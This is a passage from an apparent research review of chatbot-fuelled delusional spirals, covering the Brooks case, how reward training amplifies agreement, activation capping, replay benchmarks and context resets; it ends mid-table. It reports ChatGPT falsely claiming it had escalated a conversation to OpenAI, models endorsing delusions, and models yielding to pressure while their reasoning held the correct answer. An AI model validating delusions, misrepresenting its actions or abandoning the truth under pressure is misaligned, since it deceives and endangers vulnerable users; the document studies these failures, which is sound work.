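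Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. If all of it took place within the three weeks, that averages about 14 hours a day. ChatGPT told Brooks that his formula had limitless potential. It also led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger and that its fate depended on what he did next.

Brooks contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that nobody responded and that he became less certain. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him that they were not possible. He stopped believing them and went back to confront ChatGPT. Fortune, citing the *New York Times*, also credits Gemini with helping him break free. The agreement between these accounts is reassuring, but they are not fully independent,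 since both rely on Brooks's recollections of what he was thinking.

The cause of the spiral is in dispute. According to a second Fortune report (2025), the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT changed without warning and manipulated a man with no history of mental illness. OpenAI called the situations described in this and the related lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

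Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcript. According to Fortune's account of his analysis, ChatGPT claimed that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read, even though he had worked at the company. Claims of escalation can weaken a circuit breaker that depends on outside help, because someone who thinks a human reviewer is already involved has less reason to look for one.

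### What a second opinion changes

Three things changed when Brooks turned to Gemini. Gemini had written none of the earlier endorsements, so it had no replies of its own to stay consistent with. It was also a different model with different training. And Brooks was now asking whether the claims were true, after weeks of building on them. He could have asked the same question in a new ChatGPT conversation with memory switched off, which would also have had no earlier replies to stay consistent with, so the case can't show that using another company's model made the difference.

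Brooks also had doubts before he sought a second opinion, because the authorities had not replied to him. Someone who is still certain has little reason to ask for one, so second opinions are a limited safeguard if people have to seek them themselves. A product could offer one automatically, but no case report shows how a person who is still convinced would respond.

How the person asks probably matters as well. Pasting in the whole transcript gives the second chatbot much of the accumulated state that kept the first one going. The person can leave most of it out by stating the claim in a few neutral sentences. Michigan Public's word "eventually" suggests that even Gemini did not reject the claims immediately.

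A person can also give a second opinion. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man named Michael who posted a request for help with a programming project. A friend looked at the code and found that it either didn't run or did nothing. This kind of check is possible only for delusions that involve testable claims, such as whether code works, and not for a theory about consciousness.

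### Other ways out

Some people have escaped by questioning the same chatbot. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter summary of several cases, describes a man who asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely. ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. Relying on this is dangerous because the chatbot's context already contains the delusion, as it did when ChatGPT gave its first answer. In Shnaidman's tests, asking a model to double-check seldom restored its normal behaviour while the conversation history remained.

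Family members can see changes in sleep, spending and behaviour that a chatbot can't, but the person may not listen to them. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that directly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and the experts in 404 Media's article advise approaching the person with careful compassion. Secrecy can also prevent relatives from intervening at all. A man called James, who believed he was freeing a sentient chatbot from OpenAI, told Michigan Public that it was "a top secret mission between me and the bot". Gold notes in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James works in technology and had used ChatGPT since its release, so familiarity with the product did not protect him.

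Practical help may be easier to accept than argument. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes how a man named Thomas began to pull away from his chatbot on the night he was stranded and sleeping rough. A relative helped him get home, and he later joined an online group run by the Human Line Project. The consequences of his delusion seem to have started his recovery, and other people supported it.

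Hospital admission is the most drastic way to interrupt a spiral. A Wisconsin man spent more than 60 days in hospital for manic episodes and delusions, according to the lawsuit described in Steakin (2025), *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*. A long stay can combine treatment, sleep, other people's company and less time with the chatbot, so an improvement afterwards would be weak evidence about the effect of losing access alone.

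The closest evidence on losing access to a chatbot comes from people who cut themselves off, and it concerns compulsive use more than delusion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined 79 Reddit entries in which people rated their attempts to recover. The most common approach, in 28 entries, was to break the habit directly, often by deleting the app or account. This worked for some people, but others found it difficult or unsuccessful. Fewer entries described replacing the chatbot with another activity, but this seemed to work better, especially for people who had used the chatbot for escapist role-play and switched to something with a similar appeal.

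## Replay tests: does training against sycophancy hold in long conversations?

Retraining the model affects every user, including those who see no problem, while deleting the app protects only the person who deletes it. When tested on histories from delusional conversations, some recent models do much better than GPT-4o and others do worse. It is less certain that the improvements last through hundreds of messages or would stop a spiral from forming.

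### How a slight preference for agreement grows in training

A language model first learns to predict text, so it can imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: training the model on selected conversations, training it on people's judgements of replies, and training it to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

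Dohnány and colleagues blame sycophancy on raters' preference for validation. This preference reaches the chatbot through a reward model, which learns to predict which of two replies people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot on the reward model's predicted scores.

Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The standard training objective multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in predicted score (here, the logarithm of 1.5) and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

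If the chatbot originally gave both replies equally often and β is 1, it agrees 60% of the time after training, just as the raters would. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and it agrees 98% of the time. At that β, it would still agree 88% of the time if half the bias were removed from the scores.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

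Withdrawing the update did not remove the underlying problem. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which predates the update, and it validated most of the delusional claims they gave it. They note that reports of delusions were rare until about a year later, when successive updates had made the model more sycophantic. They don't know how much of the increase in reports came from new cases and how much from greater attention.

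### What developers can change

Developers can change the judgements, for example by asking raters to check facts before choosing or by adding pairs in which the better reply disagrees with the user. They can also change the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that rewards honest answers when nobody can check them.

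That project's debate questions have no correct answer, so its test measures whether the model gives the same true-or-false answer for five turns. This can reward the wrong behavior, because a model that always answered "true" would score perfectly. A separate set of questions guards against this by randomizing which of two options is correct.

A third approach scores replies against written principles, so a reply's popularity matters less. Nicholls and colleagues suspect this helped the safer models in their study, because general values cover situations that a list of forbidden behaviours misses. Their evidence can't establish that, because the five models they compared came from four companies and differ in much more than the use of principles.

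Principles can also have side effects. Anthropic's constitution, the document that guides Claude's training, allows Claude to say it is uncertain whether it is conscious. When Nicholls and colleagues had a user declare love for Claude Opus 4.5 in the first message of a conversation, it replied that it couldn't say confidently whether it felt the same. They suggest that this caution may have overridden the clinical judgement the situation required.

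### Steering the model while it runs

Developers can also intervene in a model's internal activity as it writes. Lu and colleagues had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each network's internal activity for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The difference is a direction inside the network, the Assistant Axis, which they can use to measure how closely a reply matches the model's usual character.

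To see what moves a model along this axis, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Drift isn't harmful in itself, since angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but harmful replies were very rare at the assistant end of the axis.

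The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before.

This seems to contradict Mehta and colleagues' estimate that the chatbot's own earlier replies sustain a delusional spiral. But one study measured internal activity and the other measured the content of messages, and 15 turns may be too few for a long history to matter. The earlier conversation also shapes the user's latest message. A practical question might bring the model back to its usual character at once, but a person deep in a delusion may rarely ask one.

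Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a floor for the model's reading on the axis. If the reading falls below it, the program adds just enough activity in the assistant direction to bring the reading back up to the floor. With a floor of 5, a reading of 3 becomes 5 and a reading of 7 stays at 7. The researchers set the floor near the assistant's average reading and applied it in 8 of 64 layers in one model and 16 of 80 in another.

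Capping would limit a runaway loop but might not reverse it. In the two-line example from the formal models, holding the chatbot's intensity at 1 would let the user's intensity rise from 1 to 2 but no further. The comparison is loose because distance from the assistant's character is not the same as the intensity of a delusion.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. Before capping, 65% to 89% of these prompts worked, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. The evidence on long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced the harm.

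This method requires access to a model's internals, so in practice only the developer or the operator of an open model can use it. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) steers a different internal property, which it calls addressivity, and measures the effect on three sycophancy benchmarks. Only one of the three tests a model over several rounds of pressure.

### Replaying real delusional conversations

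*DelusionEval* tests models on the kind of conversation that harmed users. It uses 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages, taken from the chat logs of 18 people. It includes only histories in which the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm.

For each message the person sent, the tested model reads the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 then rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. A model's score is the percentage of its replies whose rating reaches a cutoff. In earlier checks, this rating method matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

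When the researchers replayed these histories, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time. The rate in the original transcripts, mostly from GPT-4o, was 86.2%, but comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure would exaggerate the progress. The researchers picked the histories because the replies were bad, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. The original product may also have added instructions and stored memories that the replay lacks.

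The table shows the percentage of replies with four of the 16 behaviours. A high figure is good only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Uses metaphysical themes | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 65.0 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 41.1 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 54.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
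| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 85.7 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 20.8 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 85.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

GPT-5.4's overall figure was 15.6%, but its rates varied widely by behaviour. It almost never endorsed a delusion outright, but four in ten of its replies in the relevant histories used metaphysical themes. Newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on the first three behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

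A model can score low on harmful behaviours without having good judgement. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, which could happen if a model engaged weakly with everything. The sycophancy scores also need careful interpretation because they count positive affirmation. For example, a reply congratulating a person on being 30 days sober received the maximum rating.

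Letting a model reason longer before replying made little difference. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies fell by 2.6 points, which could be chance. In its reasoning, the larger Qwen model often classified the conversation as creative writing or role-play, and therefore as compatible with its safety rules.

Testing a model this way usually costs about $34 to $228, including fees for the rating model, so a developer could afford to repeat the test before every release.

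### Why more history hurt one model and helped two others

In further tests on GPT-5.4, the researchers placed more of the real conversation before each history. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For every 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points and the rate of expressions of attachment by about 6, while the rate at which the model discouraged harm fell by about 4. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

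These estimates allow for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, so its earlier endorsements don't fully explain the rise. The choice of histories may explain some of it, because only long conversations can supply 350 earlier messages, and people in very long conversations may differ from other users. The researchers held the set of histories constant in companion analyses of delusional replies and discouragement of violence, but not of self-harm.

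Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer history could make a model's replies either riskier or safer. One of them played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. They then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by one of 12 worrying messages, such as Lee proposing to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour.

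GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. The two safer models became more protective. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79 before falling to 2.47 with the full conversation.

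With no conversation history, GPT-5.2 tended to treat Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. After 50 turns, it refused to help him design experiments on reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped the role-play, admitted that it had helped build the belief and urged Lee to contact someone he knew. Gemini 3 Pro gave Lee sound advice to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but strengthened his delusion by telling him that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation.

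The two studies may agree more than they seem to. They tested different models and started from different points. Nicholls and colleagues' shortest condition is a single strange message that could be a joke or the start of a story, so the next 50 turns give the model good reason to think that Lee is unwell. *DelusionEval* starts with histories of up to 20 messages that already show the problem clearly. Another 350 messages do little to help the model recognise it, but they add a lot of text in the style the model is supposed to abandon.

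If this explanation is right, a well-trained model becomes more protective while warning signs accumulate and less protective as the conversation continues in the same vein. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell late in the conversation, which fits, but that result comes from one invented conversation, with one reply per test message. GPT-5.2's score showed no clear fall. Lee's later turns were also more extreme than his earlier ones, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content. A better test would run one model on many real conversation histories at every length from zero to several hundred messages.

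This complicates the case for resetting the context of the safer models. Clearing Lee's conversation would remove the delusional material, but also the evidence that led GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to intervene.

Both studies also suggest that flattery is the wrong thing to measure. In Nicholls and colleagues' data, praise for the user did not correlate with the risky behaviours, and several of the most damaging replies contained none. Those replies took the delusion for granted and built on it. In *DelusionEval*, extra messages increased delusional replies without clearly increasing sycophancy. Training that stopped a model from complimenting users but not from accepting their premises would therefore miss much of the danger.

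### Holding a position under pressure

Tests based on factual disputes don't cover delusions, but they give researchers a right answer to score against. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 conversations of five turns each. The benchmark records the turn at which a model first abandons its position and how many times it switches.

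*FIGS* (2026) criticizes the design because the simulated user never offers a good reason to change position, so a model that ignored all arguments would get a perfect score. In the debate questions, the user repeats the same objection word for word. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) objects that each benchmark fixes the number of turns and the content of the pushback, though both may affect the result.

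Evidence is mixed on whether models are more sycophantic over several turns than in one. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers to medical questions in 6.99% of multi-turn replies and 2.53% of single-turn replies, though one model stayed below 1% in both. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that interpret images. Pressure over several turns made their reasoning more sycophantic on a set of pathology questions and less sycophantic on the other sets.

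*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed script with Claude Sonnet 5, which plays a user who is wrong and never gives in. It chooses from 24 tactics and responds to the tested model's latest reply, for up to 25 turns. The tested model counts as having collapsed if it states the user's false belief as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions of each kind on which a model had collapsed. The figures for factual errors include a few questions that the model got wrong from the start.

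| Model | Factual errors, by turn 5 | Factual errors, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

A five-turn test misses many failures. But these totals are cumulative and can only rise with length, so they don't show that a model becomes easier to sway as the conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25% of the factual questions in the first five turns and on 27% of the remaining ones in the next five. In each later block of five turns, the share was between 11% and 17%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell from 42% to 7%. The questions left after the early turns are probably the ones on which the model is firmest, which could hide any weakening.

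Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers train them specifically not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to stick to a correct fact when a user keeps disagreeing. If so, training models against one kind of agreement may do little to prevent another.

The models usually had the right answer when they gave in. Among four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the kind of question. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement as a lie in its reasoning, then agreed in its reply. Similarly, in Nicholls and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro accurately described how it had reinforced Lee's delusions when they revealed the test and asked for an assessment. More factual or clinical knowledge would not fix either failure.

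Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. Because people in delusional spirals often express distress or affection, benchmarks built on calm disagreement probably overstate how well models would hold their positions in those conversations.

### What a fixed transcript leaves out

Testing a model on a bad conversation history inherited from another model is realistic, because when a person continues an old conversation after a product update, the new model receives its predecessor's replies. Nicholls and colleagues note that Anthropic also inserts existing conversations into its models' context in its safety evaluations.

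A replay test never feeds the model's replies back into the conversation, so two models with the same score on bad histories can behave very differently in use. Suppose each model endorses a delusion 40% of the time if its previous reply endorsed it. If its previous reply was sound, the first model endorses the delusion 5% of the time and the second 20%. Both would score 40% on a replay test that uses only bad histories. In a live conversation where the user's messages stay much the same, the first model would eventually endorse the delusion in about 8% of its replies and the second in 25%. Testing each model on sound histories as well would reveal the difference.

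Even that would cover only the model's half of the loop. In the two-line example, replay can help estimate how strongly the chatbot responds to the user and to its own past, but not how strongly the user responds to the chatbot. Growth depends on both, so we can't tell from the fall in delusional replies from 50.3% to 15.6% whether a spiral would die out or just grow more slowly.

Tang and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a responsive partner matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the challenges followed fixed scripts. It collapsed on 33% against a live opponent limited to the same four strategies, and on 50% against a live opponent with the full set of tactics. The rise from 20% to 33% is the best estimate of the effect of an opponent responding to the model's own words, though it comes from one model and 100 questions.

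The researchers forbid their simulated user to change its mind, so it still can't take full part in a feedback loop. Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech created in 2025, simulates whole conversations and has a model rate the replies for nine kinds of behaviour. According to *DelusionEval*, every model Paech tested reinforced delusions. His method allows the simulated user and the chatbot to influence each other, but how readily the user becomes more delusional depends on how the simulating model plays the part.

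Results also go out of date quickly. Nicholls and colleagues cite an audit which found that the consumer version of ChatGPT differed from the version developers use, and that one model's safety behaviour had reversed when the auditors retested it two months later. They also report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report published with the model, tracked encouragement of delusions and recorded a marked improvement on the previous generation. *DelusionEval* and *SPINE* independently test later models, but neither covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

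All these tests present the other party as a human user, so none directly measures sycophancy between agents. *SPINE* comes closest because both speakers are models. It suggests that an agent might give in to a partner that never gives in. But two working agents could both give in, and they may have test results or documents to settle a disagreement. Experiments on debates between agents study that situation more directly.

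Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the subject of the conversation also matters. The models they tested stayed near their usual character while coding, which is mildly reassuring for agents with a task. The models drifted when the conversation turned to the nature of AI, a subject close to the spiritual themes that copies of Claude reach when they have no task.

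## Controlled tests of clearing, cutting or summarising the context

Training is meant to keep a model's replies sound even when the earlier conversation is bad, while a context reset removes the conversation without changing the model. In Shnaidman's tests, deleting the history worked much more often than asking the model to ignore it. The tests also show how much of the history must be deleted.

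### Pressing a wrong answer and then withdrawing it

The test used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder material from many academic fields. For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer in advance. A scripted user argued for it in three messages, saying first that it might be right, then that they were pretty sure, and finally that it was definitely right. The user then suggested ignoring this preference. After a recovery step, such as a full retraction, the model answered the question again.

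The hysteresis gap measures how much of the pressure's effect remains after the recovery step. It is the probability that the model then gives the answer it was pressed to give, minus the probability that it gives the same answer in a clean context containing only the question. The subtraction accounts for wrong answers that the model sometimes gives without any pressure.

One TruthfulQA question is who objectively makes the best burgers. In a clean context, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered that people disagree. After the user had pressed for McDonald's and then asked the model to ignore the pressure, it answered McDonald's. Across all the TruthfulQA questions, the model gave the answer the user pressed for an average probability of 0.166 in a clean context, 0.897 at the height of the pressure and 0.665 after the request to ignore it. The hysteresis gap is 0.665 − 0.166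 = 0.499. After that request, the model gave wrong answers to 84.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context.

Larger models often recovered better. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA, but 0.262 on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the 14 pairings of model and question set, pressure raised the probability of the pressed answer from 0.10 to 0.85, and asking the model to ignore the pressure lowered it to 0.40, undoing about 60% of the effect.

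### Asking a model to forget and making it forget

The table shows in how many of the 14 pairings each recovery step restored the behaviour of the clean context.

| Recovery step | What the model still reads | Pairings restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | Whole conversation | 2 |
| User retracts the claim | Whole conversation | 2 |
| System instruction to ignore unsupported claims | Whole conversation | 2 |
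| Model told to verify the answer before giving it | Whole conversation | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A note that no user claim counts as verified, then the question | 11 |
| Rebuilt facts | The question, its options and a note excluding the user's claims | 12 |
| Deletion or truncation | The question, with no earlier turns | 14 |

The strict standard requires a gap within 0.025 of zero, accuracy no more than one percentage point below the clean level, and a match on three other measures. A model that recovers most of the way therefore counts as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B also fails on TruthfulQA because it overcorrected, choosing the pressed answer less often than it would have in a clean context. Accepting this case would raise the number of successes for a simple request only from two to three.

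Deletion leaves the same text as the clean context, so its perfect score is less informative than it seems. Shnaidman describes it as an upper bound, not a practical remedy. The neutral summary and the rebuilt facts contain nothing that favours the pressed answer, so their few failures may come from the models' sensitivity to wording. The researcher also wrote these texts in advance, so the tests show what a perfectly neutral summary can do, but not what a model would write after taking part in the conversation.

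Partial cuts were much less effective. In five pairings with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history. Removing the most forceful message left a gap of 0.408, removing the two most forceful left 0.278, and removing all three left 0.001. The mildest message alone, "I think the answer might be" followed by the wrong option, preserved 60% of the gap. In an escalating conversation the most extreme messages come last, so a chat product that drops the oldest text first keeps them longest.

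Merely mentioning the wrong answer also had some effect. The average gap was 0.303 after the full pressure and 0.165 after a neutral remark that some people mention that answer. It fell to 0.072 when the text described the answer as unsupported or incorrect, and to 0.046 when the text quoted it as a past user's claim and warned against treating it as evidence. A neutral conversation of the same length left no gap. A summary that mentions a false belief will therefore probably pass on some of that belief's influence, but less if it records who made the claim and that nobody verified it.

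Models could also recover with the whole conversation in place if they received trusted evidence. Accuracy was 0.368 after a simple request and 0.929 with the evidence, while the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. But Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmarks' own correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy with the evidence was 0.903, while no model exceeded 0.456 even after deletion, so the evidence supplied knowledge that the models lacked. The result shows that a model can use a correct answer it is given despite a bad history, but a chatbot would seldom have such decisive evidence against a person's private revelation.

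These are small open models, mostly from 2024, with at most 14 billion parameters. They answered with single letters, and nothing in the conversations resembled a delusion. Exploratory tests with free-form answers gave weaker results that varied more between models. Newer models can sometimes recover even when nothing is deleted from the context, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in Nicholls and colleagues' study. I would trust the distinction between requesting a reset and actually performing one more than any of the figures.

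### When telling a model to forget seemed to help

An experiment with commercial chatbots appears to contradict this. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety testing as betrayal. The researchers counted recurring themes in these accounts, such as shame, punishment and fear of replacement.

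In some sessions, after the fifth question, the researchers told the chatbot not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as factual memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh, but left the transcript in the context. The number of motifs then fell by 0.67 per answer, mostly because of Gemini, but the session totals did not differ clearly from those of sessions without the instruction (P = 0.18). If the 25 sessions were divided evenly among the five product versions tested, Gemini's result comes from five sessions.

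The two studies also set different standards for success. Khadangi and colleagues looked for any reduction, and by that measure Shnaidman's simple request also worked, because it undid more than half of the pressure on average. The content differed too, as nobody in the therapy sessions had argued for a particular answer. The chatbot only had to drop its own story, which may be easier for a model than taking back a concession to a user.

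Contradicting the story outright did not reduce the motifs. The correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have helped those subjects persist, much as mentioning a wrong answer helped it persist in Shnaidman's test.

A real reset, in which the researchers asked every question in a fresh chat, had little effect. These sessions still contained 96.4% as many motifs as sessions with a continuous history. The first answer contained 2.33 motifs on average in both cases. The count then rose by 0.044 per answer with a continuous history and fell by 0.037 per answer across the fresh chats. The conversation amplified the story slightly, but most of it came from the models and the questions. Deleting context will not remove a tendency that is present in the first answer, just as it would not remove the hidden anchors in Pokharel and Dantu's model of group opinion.

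### Replacing what the model said earlier

Shnaidman's histories contain both the user's claims and the model's concessions, so they can't show which of the two causes the damage. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the model's replies by giving Qwen3-8B maths problems in three forms. The model solved 90.2% when the original problem came in one message, 87.4% when one message contained the same facts in pieces, and only 65.9% when the user revealed the pieces over several turns and the model replied after each. In the multi-turn form, it had often committed to an answer before it had all the facts.

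The researchers then kept every user message but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with bland acknowledgements, such as "Received" and "Noted", of exactly the same length. This moved the model's word-by-word predictions closer to its predictions when it saw the whole problem at once. The number of turns and the amount of text stayed the same, so the shift must have come from removing the content of the earlier replies.

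A related test hid only the passages in which the model had committed to a wrong answer. In 324 of 537 cases, the model had given its earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the correct one. Hiding those passages there shifted the balance towards the correct answer by 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. In the other 213 cases, where the model already preferred the correct answer, the shift was 0.005.

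A planted mistake can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model has all the facts. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the context contained a wrong solution presented as the model's own, and to 63.1% when the wrong answer appeared as a hint in the user's message. Lin and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in wording and layout, so the comparison doesn't measure whether models are influenced more by their own answers than by users'.

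Because these experiments changed little or nothing except the model's replies, they provide stronger causal evidence than estimates from chat logs. They support Mehta and colleagues' view that a chatbot's own earlier messages help sustain a delusional spiral, although a maths problem is very different from a delusion. Mehta and colleagues also point out a conflict with research on making models more consistent with themselves, since more consistency would make a chatbot harder to correct once a conversation has gone wrong.

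Telling Qwen3-8B to reset before answering raised its accuracy on the piecemeal problems from 65.9% to 72.8%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. Training recovered about two-thirds, raising accuracy to 82.5%. Lin and colleagues trained a copy of the model that saw the piecemeal conversation to make the same predictions as a frozen copy that saw the whole problem in one message. The trained model still got 89.3% right when the researchers planted a wrong solution. Unlike training against flattery, this method targets the chatbot's influence on itself, and it doesn't require deleting any of the conversation. It is not yet known whether it would help a model abandon a delusion that the user still holds.

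Discarding a model's earlier replies would harm its later answers less than one might expect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that, in real conversations, a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply often worked as well as the full text, with about an eighth as much context. In 36.4% of cases, the user's later message made sense on its own. Omitting replies helps less when users refer back to them, according to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026). People in delusional spirals often do this as they build on a theory or a shared story. According to *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), history also seems to affect a model's answers more when the conversation stays on one topic.

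### What should trigger a reset

People absorbed in a conversation have little reason to clear it themselves, so researchers have looked for signals that a program can act on. *ERGO* (2025) monitors the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely its predictions for the next word are spread. If the uncertainty rises by more than a set amount, the program has the model rewrite all the user's messages as a single prompt and continues from that prompt alone. Before each reply, the method in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* checks the model's earlier work against what the user asked for. If it finds errors, it can discard the model's side of the conversation and rebuild the task from the user's side.

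Both methods treat the user's messages as sound and the model's as suspect. This is reasonable for a programming task but not for a delusional spiral, where the user's messages contain the delusion. ERGO's rewriting step would combine the person's scattered claims into one clear statement and give it to the model without any doubts the model had raised earlier. Its trigger might also fail, because a chatbot that has settled into a familiar style may become more certain of its next word, not less. Researchers could check this on existing logs.

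A score for delusional language, like the one that *AI Psychosis* used to steer replies, would be a more natural trigger. False alarms were common when a model labelled Mehta and colleagues' chat logs, so a program might wait for several flagged messages before deleting anything. Waiting is also risky, because resets that come slightly too far apart let the loop grow, as in the two-equation example from the formal models.

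Some evidence suggests that triggers can work better than fixed schedules, though it concerns repeated instructions, not resets. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) ran simulated conversations in which models gradually lost an assigned persona. On one scale, the persona score fell by 21.0 points without intervention and by 13.2 when the program repeated the full persona three times at fixed points. The earliest and largest benefit came from instructions about specific behaviours, sent only when drift crossed a threshold.

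Some conversations may not need a reset. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off by itself in rewriting tasks and simulated user conversations, and that reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. But those conversations had no partner who grew more extreme in response to the model.

### What summaries keep in long agent runs

Compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, is probably the most common automatic intervention in an agent's context. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that agent systems often compact the history well before the context is full, because models work less reliably with long contexts. Length triggers compaction whether or not anything has gone wrong. Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI then continue from the summary, and each later summary builds on the one before. Repeated compaction can therefore only discard more of the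 original information, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

Shortening the context can help a great deal even when the summary is poor. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, asked a small reasoning model to solve 64 unrelated multiplication problems in order. With its whole output in context, it solved 46.9% of them, and its accuracy on the last few was below 5%. The researchers then cut the context every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from a short replacement:

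| What the model continued from | Problems solved |
|---|---|
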